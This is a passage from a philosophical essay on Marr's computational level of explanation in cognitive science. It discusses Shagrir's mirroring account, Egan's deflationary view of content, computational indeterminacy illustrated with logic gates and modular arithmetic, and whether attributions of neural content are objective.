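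It would be circular to assume that the brain mirrors the eye in order to work out what the brain computes, and then cite the mirroring as a discovery. But the physiologists had independent evidence about both the input and the output. In 1968 David Robinson reported that some brainstem cells fire in proportion to head velocity, while others increase their firing in proportion to eye position during slow reflex movements, so something must convert the first kind of signal into the second.

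Without such recordings, a theorist has more freedom to choose a description of the task that fits the behaviour. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, describes how researchers who use Bayesian models often find that people's behaviour differs from the best solution to a task, and then revise their description of the task until the two roughly agree. Some critics regard this as fitting the model to the data after the fact, but Zednik thinks it can be an efficient way to find out both what a system does and why. Still, a match reached this way is weak evidence that the brain mirrors its environment.

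Shagrir and Bechtel also think Marr relied too much on common knowledge about the world. Everyone knows that objects are solid, but other useful facts about the environment take research to find. Their example is research inspired by the psychologist James Gibson on how gannets time their dives into the sea. As the bird approaches the water, the image of any patch of the surface grows, and its rate of growth can indicate how soon the bird will hit the water.

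If the bird flies straight towards a small patch at constant speed, the width of the image divided by its rate of growth equals the distance divided by the speed. For instance, an image 2 degrees wide that grows by 4 degrees per second gives a time of 0.5 seconds, which is also the time needed to cover 10 metres at 20 metres per second. A nervous system that did the first division would get the answer to the second without needing the distance or the speed. This resemblance is more interesting than the one between a sensor reading and the light that causes it, because the quantities inside the nervous system differ from those outside it.

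### Three rival accounts

Shagrir and Bechtel use their reading to criticise three other accounts of the computational level. In one, which many philosophers hold, the level states a task, such as turning information about light into information about edges, and the explanation comes at the level of algorithms. Shagrir and Bechtel agree that edge detection is what needs explaining, but they object that people often describe such tasks before they have any computational theory. Before Marr proposed his theories, for example, neuroscientists knew that some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. If describing a task were enough, Marr's computational level would add very little.

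This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the computational level only names a task. It does not refute Burge, who can accept both the mathematics and the facts about surfaces and still hold that the theory classifies visual states by what they represent.

They argue, against Egan, that a mathematical formula explains edge detection only together with facts about the environment. They quote a 2010 paper in which she says that Marr's filter belongs to a class of mathematical devices that have "nothing essentially to do with the transduction of light". They think this describes what the system does but not why. The formula would be equally true of the filter in a world where zero-crossings had nothing to do with objects, so it cannot by itself explain how anyone detects an edge.

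Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver regard Marr's computational and algorithmic levels as incomplete descriptions of a mechanism, which scientists later fill in with details about its parts. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that these details would not explain why the mechanism computes one function and not another. We could trace every connection from the retina to the visual cortex and still need to look at the scene to learn why this circuit helps with edges rather than colours.

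Zednik accepts Shagrir's account of why a function is appropriate but thinks that mechanists can accommodate it. He points out that Craver and Bechtel have described how scientists study a mechanism by looking at the larger system or environment in which it operates. On this broader view, a mechanistic explanation includes why the function is appropriate. Zednik and Shagrir therefore agree about what scientists need to find out, and differ mainly over what to call a mechanistic explanation.

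### Egan's reply

Egan can reply that her ecological component already contains the environmental facts that Shagrir and Bechtel say she leaves out. Since 2014 she has counted these facts as part of the theory proper. Shagrir and Bechtel posted a preprint of their criticism that year, and it discusses her papers from 1991, 1995 and 2010. Their criticism is reasonable when applied to her 1992 view that environmental facts supplement the theory, but it doesn't apply to her later view.

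Shagrir and Bechtel also concede to her that what the cells of the retina and the primary visual cortex represent has no explanatory role at the computational level, and may be only a gloss on the mathematics. They distinguish the physical facts that the "why" element uses from the contents of the representations. For example, it is a physical fact that most surfaces are smooth, whether or not any cell represents it.

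Little dispute remains over whether facts about the environment belong to the theory, but Egan and Shagrir still differ about how the theory must use them. Egan requires them to explain why computing the function in that environment amounts to exercising the capacity, and Shagrir thinks they do so by revealing a shared mathematical structure.

Egan's own example of reaching for a cup fits Shagrir's account well. Normally, the difference that the brain computes matches the cup's actual position relative to the hand. Distorting glasses break this match, and the reach fails. Egan can accept this description of the case without agreeing that every computational theory has to work this way.

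### Resemblance without representation

It is less clear whether Shagrir can explain the resemblance without saying what the internal states represent. In 2010 he described the resemblance as holding between cells and what they represent. His later definition of mirroring drops this condition and requires only a suitable pairing between what is inside the system and what is outside it.

But suitable pairings are easy to find. If water runs into a bath at 10 litres per second for 0.2 seconds, the bath gains 2 litres, so the neural integrator mirrors the bath just as well as it mirrors the eye. Shagrir himself mentions the familiar objection that a system that shares its structure with one thing also shares it with many others, most of which it does not represent. To explain why integration is useful to the brain, we therefore need a reason to compare the network with the eye rather than the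 bath.

Shagrir can say that the network represents the eye's velocity and position, while Egan can point to its causal connections. Signals from the inner ear reach the network, and its output controls the eye muscles, but nothing connects it to the bath. For the integrator, these connections seem to be enough, because we can describe them and explain why a stored shift of 2 produces the right movement without mentioning content.

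Causal connections give less guidance about edges. A zero-crossing depends on the light that reaches the eye, the surface that reflected it, and the lamp that produced it. To decide which of these matters, we need to know what the visual system is for. If we want to explain how people see objects, we will compare zero-crossings with the boundaries of objects. Egan accepts that we describe such abilities in terms of content before we have a theory of them, so she can say that content helps us choose what to explain but is not part of the explanation.

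That is a good defence of her position, but it means we cannot select the relevant resemblance by looking only at the mathematics and the wiring. Shagrir separately argues that content helps determine which function a system computes.

The point also matters to philosophers who doubt that the mind uses representations at all. According to Artiga (2024), the concept of structural representation is meant to identify processes that are hard to explain without representations. If Egan's causal explanation of the integrator is complete, then a network's sharing its structure with the eye does not show that we need representations to explain the network. Shagrir avoids this dispute by treating mirroring and representing as separate conditions and taking no position on how far they overlap.

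### When nothing outside matches

Some devices handle representations without mirroring anything. A film projector, for example, shows one frame after another. If someone rearranges the frames, the story changes but the projector works as before. Its operation therefore does not mirror the relations between the scenes, and Shagrir concludes that the projector does not compute.

Shagrir says the same about a mechanical addition table for children. Suppose choosing 3 and then 4 lights up a square marked 7, and choosing 4 and then 3 lights up a different square also marked 7. We could relabel the second square 8 without changing the mechanism, so nothing in the mechanism guarantees that order makes no difference. He therefore thinks the mechanism is very unlikely to implement addition. But if both orders lit up the same square, order would no longer matter and this argument would not apply,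 even though the device would still look up each answer.

These examples show what the account excludes, but few people would have said that a film projector computes. A better test is an operation that is useful to a system but mirrors nothing relevant outside it. Suppose that light intensities run from 1 to 10,000 and a nerve cell can fire at most 100 times per second. If the cell's firing rate is the square root of the intensity, an intensity of 400 gives 20 impulses per second and 10,000 gives 100. The square root is useful because it fits the signal into the cell's range, but it need not correspond to any relation in the scene.

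Shagrir could answer that the square root is only a way of encoding intensity, which Marr would assign to the level of representation and algorithm. That seems right if later processes use the signal only to recover the original intensity.

The blur in Marr's own formula, ∇²G ∗ I, which he offered as a statement of what the retina computes, cannot be explained in the same way. Nothing in the scene blurs the boundary between a dark object and a bright wall. Marr and Hildreth chose the Gaussian as the best compromise between their two requirements for the blur. Their reasoning draws on facts about the world, since the physical causes of intensity changes have definite locations, but it does not depend on blurring resembling anything in the world.

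We could invent a counterpart to any formula's output by applying the same formula to the light in the scene. The blurred version of the light that the filtered image might be said to mirror is one such counterpart, because we obtain it only by applying Marr's formula.

Bechtel and Shagrir cite Marr's remark that a computational theory shows that what is computed is "optimal in some sense", and in 2018 Shagrir described explanations by optimality as complementary to his own. If some parts of a function suit a task because they are the best compromise, then resemblance is only one way for the "why" element to explain the fit between function and task. Resemblance accounts very well for the neural integrator and fairly well for the use of derivatives in edge detection, but not for the blur.

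## One mechanism, several functions

Egan and Shagrir both say that a computational theory specifies a mathematical function, so they have to say which function a given mechanism computes. The mechanism's physical behaviour often leaves more than one candidate. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude in *The indeterminacy of computation* that the dynamics of a physical system do not determine what function it computes, except in special cases. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. Copeland and Shagrir (2026) give a strong definition in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, on which a system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which of them it actually computes. Much of the debate is about whether there is such a fact and, if so, whether it is a fact about content.

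Egan's realization and interpretation functions both leave room for choice. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish the choice of how to group physical states from the choice of which numbers or truth values to pair with them. They point out that philosophers had usually treated the two choices as one problem.

### Changing the labels

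A logic gate is a small circuit whose inputs and outputs stand for true and false. Suppose every voltage in a two-input gate is either high or low, and the output is high when at least one input is high.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | T, T → T | F, F → F |
| High | Low | High | T, F → T | F, T → F |
| Low | High | High | F, T → T | T, F → F |
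| Low | Low | Low | F, F → F | T, T → T |

If high means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. If low means true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. The circuit is the same either way. But an inverter, which turns high into low and low into high, computes NOT on both readings.

The same thing happens with numbers. In arithmetic modulo 4, we count 0, 1, 2, 3 and then start again at 0, so 3 + 2 = 1. Suppose a device has four states and follows this rule for every pair of inputs:

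| + (modulo 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Now relabel the states 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 4, 3, in that order:

| × (modulo 5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Every entry is now the product of its row and column modulo 5 (the remainder after dividing by 5). For example, 3 + 3 = 2 has become 3 × 3 = 4, because 9 leaves a remainder of 4. This works because the new labels 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2 modulo 5, with 3 being the remainder of 8. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, and 2⁴ = 16 leaves a remainder of 1, so the products start again after four steps just as the sums do.

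Papayannopoulos and colleagues give a more general rule that any device that adds, including Egan's adding box, also multiplies if we read each number x as 2ˣ. Slide rules rely on this kind of relabelling. Moving one scale along the other adds two lengths, but the lengths are the logarithms of the printed numbers, so the user reads off a product.

If the four states were rising voltages, requiring the numbers to rise with the voltage would exclude the labels 1, 2, 4, 3, because the highest voltage would get a smaller number than the one below it. But the requirement would not exclude the general rule, because reading each x as 2ˣ preserves the order. It also could not be applied to a device whose states were four patterns of activity with no natural order.

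### Moving the cut

In 2001, Shagrir described a gate that raises a different problem. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. To treat it as an ordinary two-valued gate, we have to choose the voltage above which a signal counts as 1 instead of 0.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | Cut at 5 volts | Cut at 2.5 volts |
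|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, low | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if the cut is at 5 volts and OR if it is at 2.5 volts. The difference comes from putting the middle voltages in a different group. The labels are not swapped, since the higher group of voltages counts as 1 in both cases.

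Shagrir combines this gate with another to make an adding device that he takes from the philosopher Ned Block. Both gates receive the same two digits. With the cut at 5, the other gate computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. The AND gate gives the left digit of the sum and the XOR gate gives the right digit, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is two in binary. With the cut at 2.5, both gates compute OR, so the device gives 11 whenever at least one input is 1 and does not add.

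The two readings might cancel out in a larger circuit, so that the whole circuit would compute the same function wherever we put the cut. Shagrir reports a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that this is extremely unlikely once a function involves five or more such gates. He claims only that some systems implement more than one structure, even when we group their states in sensible ways, not that every object computes every function.

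### Four steps to content

Shagrir uses the three-state gate to argue that content helps to determine what a system computes. The argument has four steps:

1. A cognitive system may implement several formal structures at once.
2. A computational theory classifies the system only by the structure that underlies the task in question.
3. Something besides the implemented structures must therefore determine which of them counts.
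4. The content of the system's states at least partly determines this.

A formal structure here is a pattern such as AND, or the whole pattern of the adding device. A system implements a formal structure if its physical states, suitably grouped, follow the pattern.

To support the second step, Shagrir imagines that Mary's and Paul's visual systems recover depth from disparity in the same way, but that one of Mary's neurons happens to have three stable levels. Her visual system then implements a structure that Paul's does not. If vision scientists had to count every structure that a brain implements, they would have to describe Mary and Paul differently, and they might never find two people to whom the same theory applied.

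One could object that scientists choose which task to study, so the choice of structure reflects their interests rather than the nature of the system. Shagrir replies that scientists can choose whether to explain how a part of the brain extracts depth, but it extracts depth whatever they choose. This reply shows that systems perform tasks whether or not anyone studies them, but it doesn't show that we need content to say what those tasks are.

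The fourth step proceeds by elimination. The system's internal physical properties cannot single out one structure, because they support all of them equally. The particular devices that feed signals into the system cannot do so either, because the visual system would still perform the same computation if we replaced the eye's receptors with other devices that supplied the same light intensities. That leaves the environmental features and conscious experiences that correlate with the neural states. Shagrir says these are exactly the features we associate with content.

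The fourth step needs more support. A feature of the environment that causes a neural state may help to give that state its content, but we can mention the cause without mentioning the content. Someone who thinks the causes are enough can accept the rest of the argument and reject this step.

Shagrir also uses the argument to interpret Marr's advice to begin at the computational level. On his reading, a neural mechanism implements too many algorithms for scientists to tell which one matters unless they know what problem vision solves. Marr's reason was not that the brain's workings are hidden, since he said that algorithms and mechanisms are more accessible empirically than the computational level. His words allow Shagrir's reading but do not require it. He said that an algorithm is easier to understand if we know what problem it solves, which would be true even if the brain implemented only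 one.

### Which changes of content matter

Shagrir thinks that some changes of content leave the computation the same. He imagines a neuron that fires at up to 10 millivolts. If it fires below 5 when green objects are present and above 5 when red ones are, we should divide its outputs at 5. If it instead fired below 5 for round objects and above 5 for rectangular ones, we should still divide them at 5. Shagrir concludes that only formal relations among the represented things matter to the computation, such as whether they belong to the same class.

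His later version uses apples and oranges. Applied to the three-state gate, it gives these results, with the higher group of voltages counting as 1:

| Low voltage | Middle voltage | High voltage | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Apples | Oranges | AND |
| Apples | Oranges | Oranges | OR |
| Green | Green | Red | AND |
| Green | Red | Red | OR |

Replacing fruit with colours doesn't change the computation, but changing what the middle voltage stands for does, because it changes which voltages have the same content. On this basis, Shagrir places himself between Burge and Egan. He agrees with Burge that what a system computes can vary with content, and with Egan that the computation stays the same when the same vehicles get new contents. But he adds that some changes of content result in different vehicles.

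Sameness and difference of content can determine where to put the cut, but not which group counts as 1. If apples counted as 1 and oranges as 0, the first row of the table would give OR. To deal with relabelling, Shagrir needs a richer relation among the things represented. He has one, because he says an AND gate mirrors the intersection of two classes (what belongs to both) and an OR gate mirrors their union (what belongs to either).

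### The visex and the audex with different cuts

Shagrir thinks Egan was right to call Davies's visex and audex computationally the same, because in the original example one formal structure served both the visual and the auditory task. He changes the example so that a different structure serves each task.

In the altered visex, receptors fire below 5 millivolts for one kind of light intensity and above 5 for another. In the altered audex, the same receptors fire below 2.5 millivolts for one kind of sound and above 2.5 for another. Suppose a gate in each component behaves like the three-state gate and receives inputs of 3 and 6 millivolts. Both gates then give an output in the middle range, between 2.5 and 5. In the visex, where voltages below 5 count as 0, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the output is 0, as AND requires. In the audex, where voltages above 2.5 count as 1, both inputs and the output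 are 1, as OR requires.

Shagrir makes the same criticism of Burge. Burge and Egan both assumed that if we moved a visual system to a world of spiky objects, the same formal structure would underlie how it matches the two images. Burge could then point only to the change of content, and Egan could accept that change but deny that the computation was different. Shagrir replies that the visual system might receive different stimuli there, and that a different formal structure might then underlie what it does. He does not describe an actual case.

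The altered example is a problem for Egan because AND and OR are different mathematical functions, so she cannot dismiss the difference between the components as merely one of content. But swapping the components would still not change either creature's behaviour. If this makes them computationally the same mechanism, then the function each component contributes to its task does not determine what kind of mechanism it is. If they are different mechanisms, physical duplicates can differ computationally.

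Like the original, the altered example does not show that a person's computations depend on the external environment, because the rest of the brain might be enough to give the visex's states their content. Shagrir therefore concludes only that if content depends on the external environment, so do computational theories of cognition.

### One gate and two arms

In January 2026, in a symposium on Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir asked how her theory deals with indeterminacy. He described a gate that connects two pressure sensors, on the left and right of a grasping surface, to a movable arm. Suppose the gate's output is high when at least one input is high, and low otherwise. In one setting, pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm.

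| Pressure | First setting: voltages | First setting: arm | Second setting: voltages | Second setting: arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | High, high → high | Moves | Low, low → low | Moves |
| Left only | High, low → high | Moves | Low, high → high | Still |
| Right only | Low, high → high | Moves | High, low → high | Still |
| Neither side | Low, low → low | Still | High, high → high | Still |

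It makes sense to explain the arm's movement by OR in the first setting and by AND in the second. In a reply to Facchin, Egan had dismissed deviant interpretations, arguing that they explain nothing. Shagrir points out that neither interpretation is deviant here, because each explains the movement in one setting. The gate is the same in both settings, so something outside it must determine which function explains the movement. He proposes that the determining factor is what the voltages represent. In the first setting a high output represents pressure on the left or the right, and in the second a low output represents pressure on both sides.

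Egan treats the attribution of cognitive content as a gloss, but says that computational structures are as real as written texts and maps. If content determines which function a system computes, the description of the computation is partly a gloss too.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the facts that make the difference are causal. How the gate responds to given voltages is an internal fact that depends on its causal organisation. The external facts concern how differences in voltage affect behaviour, not what represents what. They may support a description in terms of content, but the content does not explain the movement or determine what the gate computes. Once we specify how the gate behaves under different input voltages, she says, "there is nothing indeterminate" about its computational description.

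Egan is right that we can describe the difference in terms of wiring, without mentioning content. Pressure raises the voltage in one setting and lowers it in the other, and the arm responds to a high output in the first and a low output in the second. Her claim that the gate's own behaviour leaves nothing indeterminate is less convincing. Its responses to every pair of voltages form the same table of highs and lows in both settings, and that table fits both AND and OR.

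The wiring that distinguishes the settings is outside the gate. If it determines which function the gate computes, two identical gates can compute different functions, which conflicts with Egan's view that the visex and the audex are computationally the same. She could avoid this conflict by treating the sensors, gate and arm as one system, because the two complete systems are physically different. But then she could no longer say which function the gate computes on its own.

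Even the complete system has two descriptions. In the first setting, the arm moves if there is pressure on the left *or* the right, and it stays still if there is no pressure on the left *and* none on the right. These describe the same facts, one by applying OR to the presence of pressure and the other by applying AND to its absence. We prefer the OR description if we want to explain movement rather than stillness.

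Shagrir's solution has trouble here too. If a high voltage represents pressure and a low one represents its absence, we still have to decide whether presence or absence counts as true. Presence is the natural choice, but that choice depends on more than what the voltages represent.

Some philosophers accept that scientists' explanatory aims decide which function is relevant. Papayannopoulos and colleagues count Egan among them, citing a 2012 paper of hers. If she still takes this view, mathematical content on her account depends partly on our interests, as she says cognitive content does. That would make it harder for her to justify keeping mathematical content in the theory while assigning cognitive content to the gloss.

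In the same symposium, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies raise a related worry about grouping. They argue that neuroscientists depend on content to identify vehicles, because they look for neural activity that correlates with whatever they take it to represent. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that neuroscientists look for correlations with experimental variables, such as a feature of a stimulus, but says that these variables help determine content and are not themselves content. A scientist may first suppose that certain cells represent edges, then revise this description once she knows precisely what the cells respond to.

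The same answer might work for Shagrir's neuron. We could put the cut at 5 because green things cause firing below that level and red things cause firing above it. But suppose dark green things make the neuron fire at 2 and light green things make it fire at 4. A cut at 2.5 would then also match a real difference among the causes. To prefer the cut at 5, Egan needs a reason to group the two greens. She could look for one in how later processes use the signal, or in the capacity she wants to explain.

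### Leaving interpretation out

Other philosophers deny that a gate's computational identity involves AND or OR. In Joe Dewhurst's mechanistic account, as Shagrir describes it, the three-state gate's identity consists in its physical mechanism and how it handles three ranges of voltage, so a gate that used different voltages could not be computationally the same. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this result by replacing the ranges with letters, so that any gate with the same pattern of As, Bs and Cs counts as equivalent. He accepts that we may describe the gate as computing OR, but says that this goes beyond identifying the computation, which is "more basic, and non-semantic".

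If only the letters matter, relabelling makes no difference. The problem of where to put the cut also disappears, because the three-state table contains both the AND and the OR tables. But Shagrir objects that these accounts make computational equivalence too rare. Suppose two sensors sort fruit using the same two-valued structure, and one of them turns out to have an extra stable level. Coelho Mollo would call them computationally different, and he accepts this because the extra level makes the device more versatile. Dewhurst admits that his account might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent, and calls this "a serious issue".

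Dewhurst suggests that experts could pick out the properties relevant to what they want to explain, as a physicist may treat a wooden bar and a metal bar alike because they have the same temperature. Shagrir replies with a dilemma. If a system's only computational property is its complete structure, the experts have nothing to choose from. If AND and OR are also among its computational properties, the experts can choose one of them, which is the second step of Shagrir's argument.

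Without interpretation, the function-theoretic reading cannot specify which mathematical function a mechanism computes. A table of letters does not distinguish addition modulo 4 from multiplication modulo 5. It also does not specify that the retina applies a Laplacian, or that the brain subtracts one position from another to guide the hand. Shagrir points out that if a computational theory contains only such a table, mathematical content becomes a gloss, just as cognitive content is. This view is close to Chomsky's position, which Egan rejected.

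### Looking further from the mechanism

In 2015, Gualtiero Piccinini agreed with Shagrir that facts outside a mechanism can determine which function it computes, but denied that they need to be facts about content. He thought it was enough to look at how the mechanism interacts with its immediate surroundings. For a nervous system, those surroundings might extend no further than the sensory receptors and the muscle fibres. If the three-state gate controls an arm that moves only when the output is high, the relevant function is AND.

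Shagrir answers by looking more closely at the arm. Suppose a middle output actually moves it a little. If we count only large movements, the gate computes AND, but if we count any movement, it computes OR. We might look beyond the arm and find that only the large movements reach apples, which would favour AND. But the smaller movements might turn out to reach small apples, which would favour OR.

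This is a fair challenge to Piccinini, but it isn't clear that appealing to content avoids the same problem. If the middle output represents small apples and the high output represents large ones, the two have the same content when we consider only the kind of object represented, but different contents when we consider its size. Shagrir's solution works only if we already know which similarities of content matter.

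Shagrir also considers a conflict between content and behaviour. Suppose low outputs represent apples, middle and high outputs represent oranges, and only high outputs move the arm. We then need OR to explain how the device sorts fruit and AND to explain how it moves the arm. Shagrir concludes that content can determine which structure is relevant, because scientists do offer computational explanations of tasks they describe by content, such as detecting edges. But the example also supports the more modest conclusion that the gate may compute both functions, with a different explanation drawing on each.

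In the symposium, Shagrir notes that other philosophers, including Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025), look beyond the body to facts about the environment. They explain what a mechanism computes by its teleological function, which is roughly the effect that led selection to preserve it. If an arm's ancestors survived because large movements brought them apples, that history could make AND the function the mechanism computes. The history distinguishes large movements from small ones without requiring the voltages to represent fruit.

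This approach lets a theory specify a mathematical function without specifying cognitive content, as Egan wants. But it makes the function depend on a mechanism's history and surroundings, so two physically identical mechanisms could compute different functions. Egan could keep her view that Marr's top level is mathematical, but she would have to give up her claim that physical duplicates are computational duplicates and could no longer use her view of Marr to defend individualism.

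Appealing to content creates a problem for anyone who, like Egan, wants computational theories to provide a foundation for the study of mind. Piccinini objects that explaining content in terms of computation is circular if we already need content to say what a system computes. Shagrir answers that a theory can avoid the circle by also explaining the relevant content in terms that are neither mental nor semantic. This reply is coherent, but it means that computation cannot be the starting point.

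### Isomorphism and perspective

Klein argues for "Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy", the title of a forthcoming paper. Two structures are isomorphic if relabelling turns one into the other without changing the pattern. We could use this idea to count isomorphic structures as the same computation. Addition modulo 4 and multiplication modulo 5 would then be the same computation. The AND and OR in the table for the simple gate would be too, so there would be no need to choose between them.

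This deals well with relabelling, but it does not solve every problem about grouping. The XOR gate in Block's adding device computes OR when we move the cut to 2.5 volts. XOR is true for two of the four pairs of inputs, and OR is true for three. Swapping true and false can change the number of true outputs from three to one, but not to two, so the functions are not isomorphic, and we still have to say which one the gate computes.

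Shagrir includes Klein among those who leave interpretation out of computational theories. This weakens Egan's position less than a bare table of voltages does, because an isomorphism class still describes an abstract mathematical pattern. But "addition" and "subtraction" would no longer describe the computation more accurately than any other labels for the same pattern. Egan would have to say that the theory specifies what these functions have in common, rather than one of them.

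André Curtis-Trudel argues that what a system computes is relative to a way of labelling it. If high voltage means true, the simple gate computes OR, and if low means true, it computes AND. Once we specify the labels, which function the gate computes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground. The explanatory context determines which labelling is relevant.

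That context need not make the choice arbitrary. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that scientists can use the methods that confirm physical hypotheses to choose rationally between computational descriptions. But good reasons for choosing a description don't show that it is the only correct one. Shagrir suspects that views that appeal to an explanatory perspective are not realist enough for Egan. On Curtis-Trudel's view, the retina computes ∇²G ∗ I relative to one way of pairing its activity with numbers, and another pairing could make a different formula true of the same cells.

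## Whether attributions of content are objective

A scientist who labels a mechanism's states to suit a particular explanation may still be describing something real. Egan accepts this about computation but thinks the cognitive content of a state always depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. Burge, by contrast, regards perceptual content as a real feature of the mind that scientists discover.

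In this dispute, calling an attribution of content "objective" can mean three things. The attribution may be independent of the theorist's interests, so that it would be just as true if she wanted to explain something else. It may be determinate, meaning that the facts single out one content. Or it may be testable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

A fact can depend on our interests and still be determinate. Whether a suitcase is too heavy depends on what we want to do with it, but if we want to take it on a plane with a 23-kilogram limit, a scale will settle the question. Conversely, a cloud exists regardless of anyone's interests, but it has no exact boundary.

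### One signal in a frog

Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) gives the fullest version of her view. In her precis of the book, Egan summarises it in three claims:

1. We can treat a mental or neural state as a representation without supposing that some special relation connects it to what it is about.
2. Mental states do not have their content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
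3. People always attribute content to mental states for practical reasons. Doing so helps them describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

Egan calls this account deflationary. It lies between realism, which treats representations with content as real parts of the mind, and fictionalism, which treats them as only a useful fiction. She thinks the vehicles are real but their content belongs to our description of them.

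The third claim does not make content arbitrary, because Egan's ecological component includes reliable correlations between internal states and things in the environment, and these exist regardless of what anyone wants to explain. But she thinks there are usually several such correlations, and that a theorist's aims help determine which of them the theorist treats as the content.

Egan's example is a frog that catches flies with its tongue. The internal state that triggers the tongue correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. In the comments on her precis, Egan says that a theorist may choose "fly" to explain the frog's role in its environmental niche, "food" to explain how the process helps the frog survive, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works.

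The choice affects when the frog makes a mistake. Suppose the same internal state occurs in all four of these cases:

| What passes the frog | If the state means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A fly that frogs cannot digest | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
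| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

Scientists can test which objects make a frog snap and which ones nourish it. If flies never produced the frog's mental state, scientists would stop saying that the state meant "fly". But these tests do not settle whether the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, and Egan says that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. On her view, the attribution of content can be partly tested, but it depends on the theorist's interests and becomes determinate only when the theorist has chosen what to explain.

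A reader of the precis objected that interests must then affect the whole theory. He argued that even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" interprets it, since we could describe the same processes in purely chemical terms. Egan agreed that scientists describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but denied that their explanations must also refer to content. This reply is reasonable, because a biologist's interests may lead her to study the nerves between the frog's eye and tongue without affecting how those nerves are connected.

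In *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) objects that indeterminacy does not support Egan's conclusion. If we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works and what system and environment it is in.

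Egan can agree that some attributions are better, because she holds only that our interests fill in what the objective facts leave open. But perhaps those gaps don't need filling. The frog's state might represent something like prey, with no fact about whether indigestible flies count, just as a cloud has no exact edge. Its content would then be independent of our interests without being fully determinate. To rule this out, Egan has to appeal to scientific practice. As Facchin notes in setting out Egan's view, we say that the retina represents edges, not "edges or shadows". If scientists mean such statements precisely, something must explain the precision, but they may be speaking loosely.

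Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says that a state of the same kind could have had a different content. An aneroid barometer can also serve as an altimeter. Near sea level, a 12-hectopascal fall in air pressure might mean that a storm is coming or that a hiker has climbed 100 metres. As with the visex and the audex, the fact that one mechanism can do both jobs does not settle how to classify it.

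### What keeps the frog alive

Nicholas Shea thinks that causal facts can determine content, a role Egan assigns to the theorist's interests. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he ties content to what he calls stabilisation, the process by which learning or natural selection preserves a pattern of behaviour because of its results.

He gives the example of a rat in a maze. At location L, the rat sees where some food is, works out a route and sets off. It has set off from L before and found food, and this reinforced both the behaviour and the internal processing that led to it. A particular brain cell fired at the time. Its firing made three things more likely to be true:

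- The rat was at L.
- There was a little black dot on the floor.
- Certain landmarks were visible at certain angles to one another.

According to Shea, only the first helped to cause the stabilisation. The rat reached food because it set off in that direction from L. If someone had wiped the dot off the floor, the same route would still have led to the food. The cell's firing therefore represents that the rat is at L.

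The frog survives because its tongue lands on a fly, and the fly's colour does not nourish it. Shea compares this with weighing an object. Larger objects are often heavier, but it is their mass that tips the scales. His account favours "fly" or "food" over "small dark moving thing" without referring to what anyone wants to explain. He admits that it may not settle whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". He also thinks that in a real animal such an early signal would usually serve several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing".

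Egan, in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea gets determinate content only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. For example, we can explain a frog's survival by saying that there was a little black thing within reach, as long as we add that most little black things in the area are flies. Shea prefers the explanation that doesn't need this addition, and Egan suspects that the preference reflects our interests. Shea replies that the preferred explanation is clearer because it mentions the actual causes, and that the causes fix the content. Similarly, he says, longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but a text's length depends on the number of words, not on how hard it is to explain.

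This is a good answer to the charge that Shea chooses explanations for their clarity. It is less clear why the causes of survival, rather than the causes of the signal, should fix the content. Both are equally objective, since light from a small dark object triggers the frog's tongue and the fly's nutrients keep the frog alive. Shea thinks that content belongs to a natural cluster of properties, which includes the link to stabilisation and explains why so many systems use representations. Egan could accept every causal fact in the cluster and still say that we call one of them "the content" because we are interested in success.

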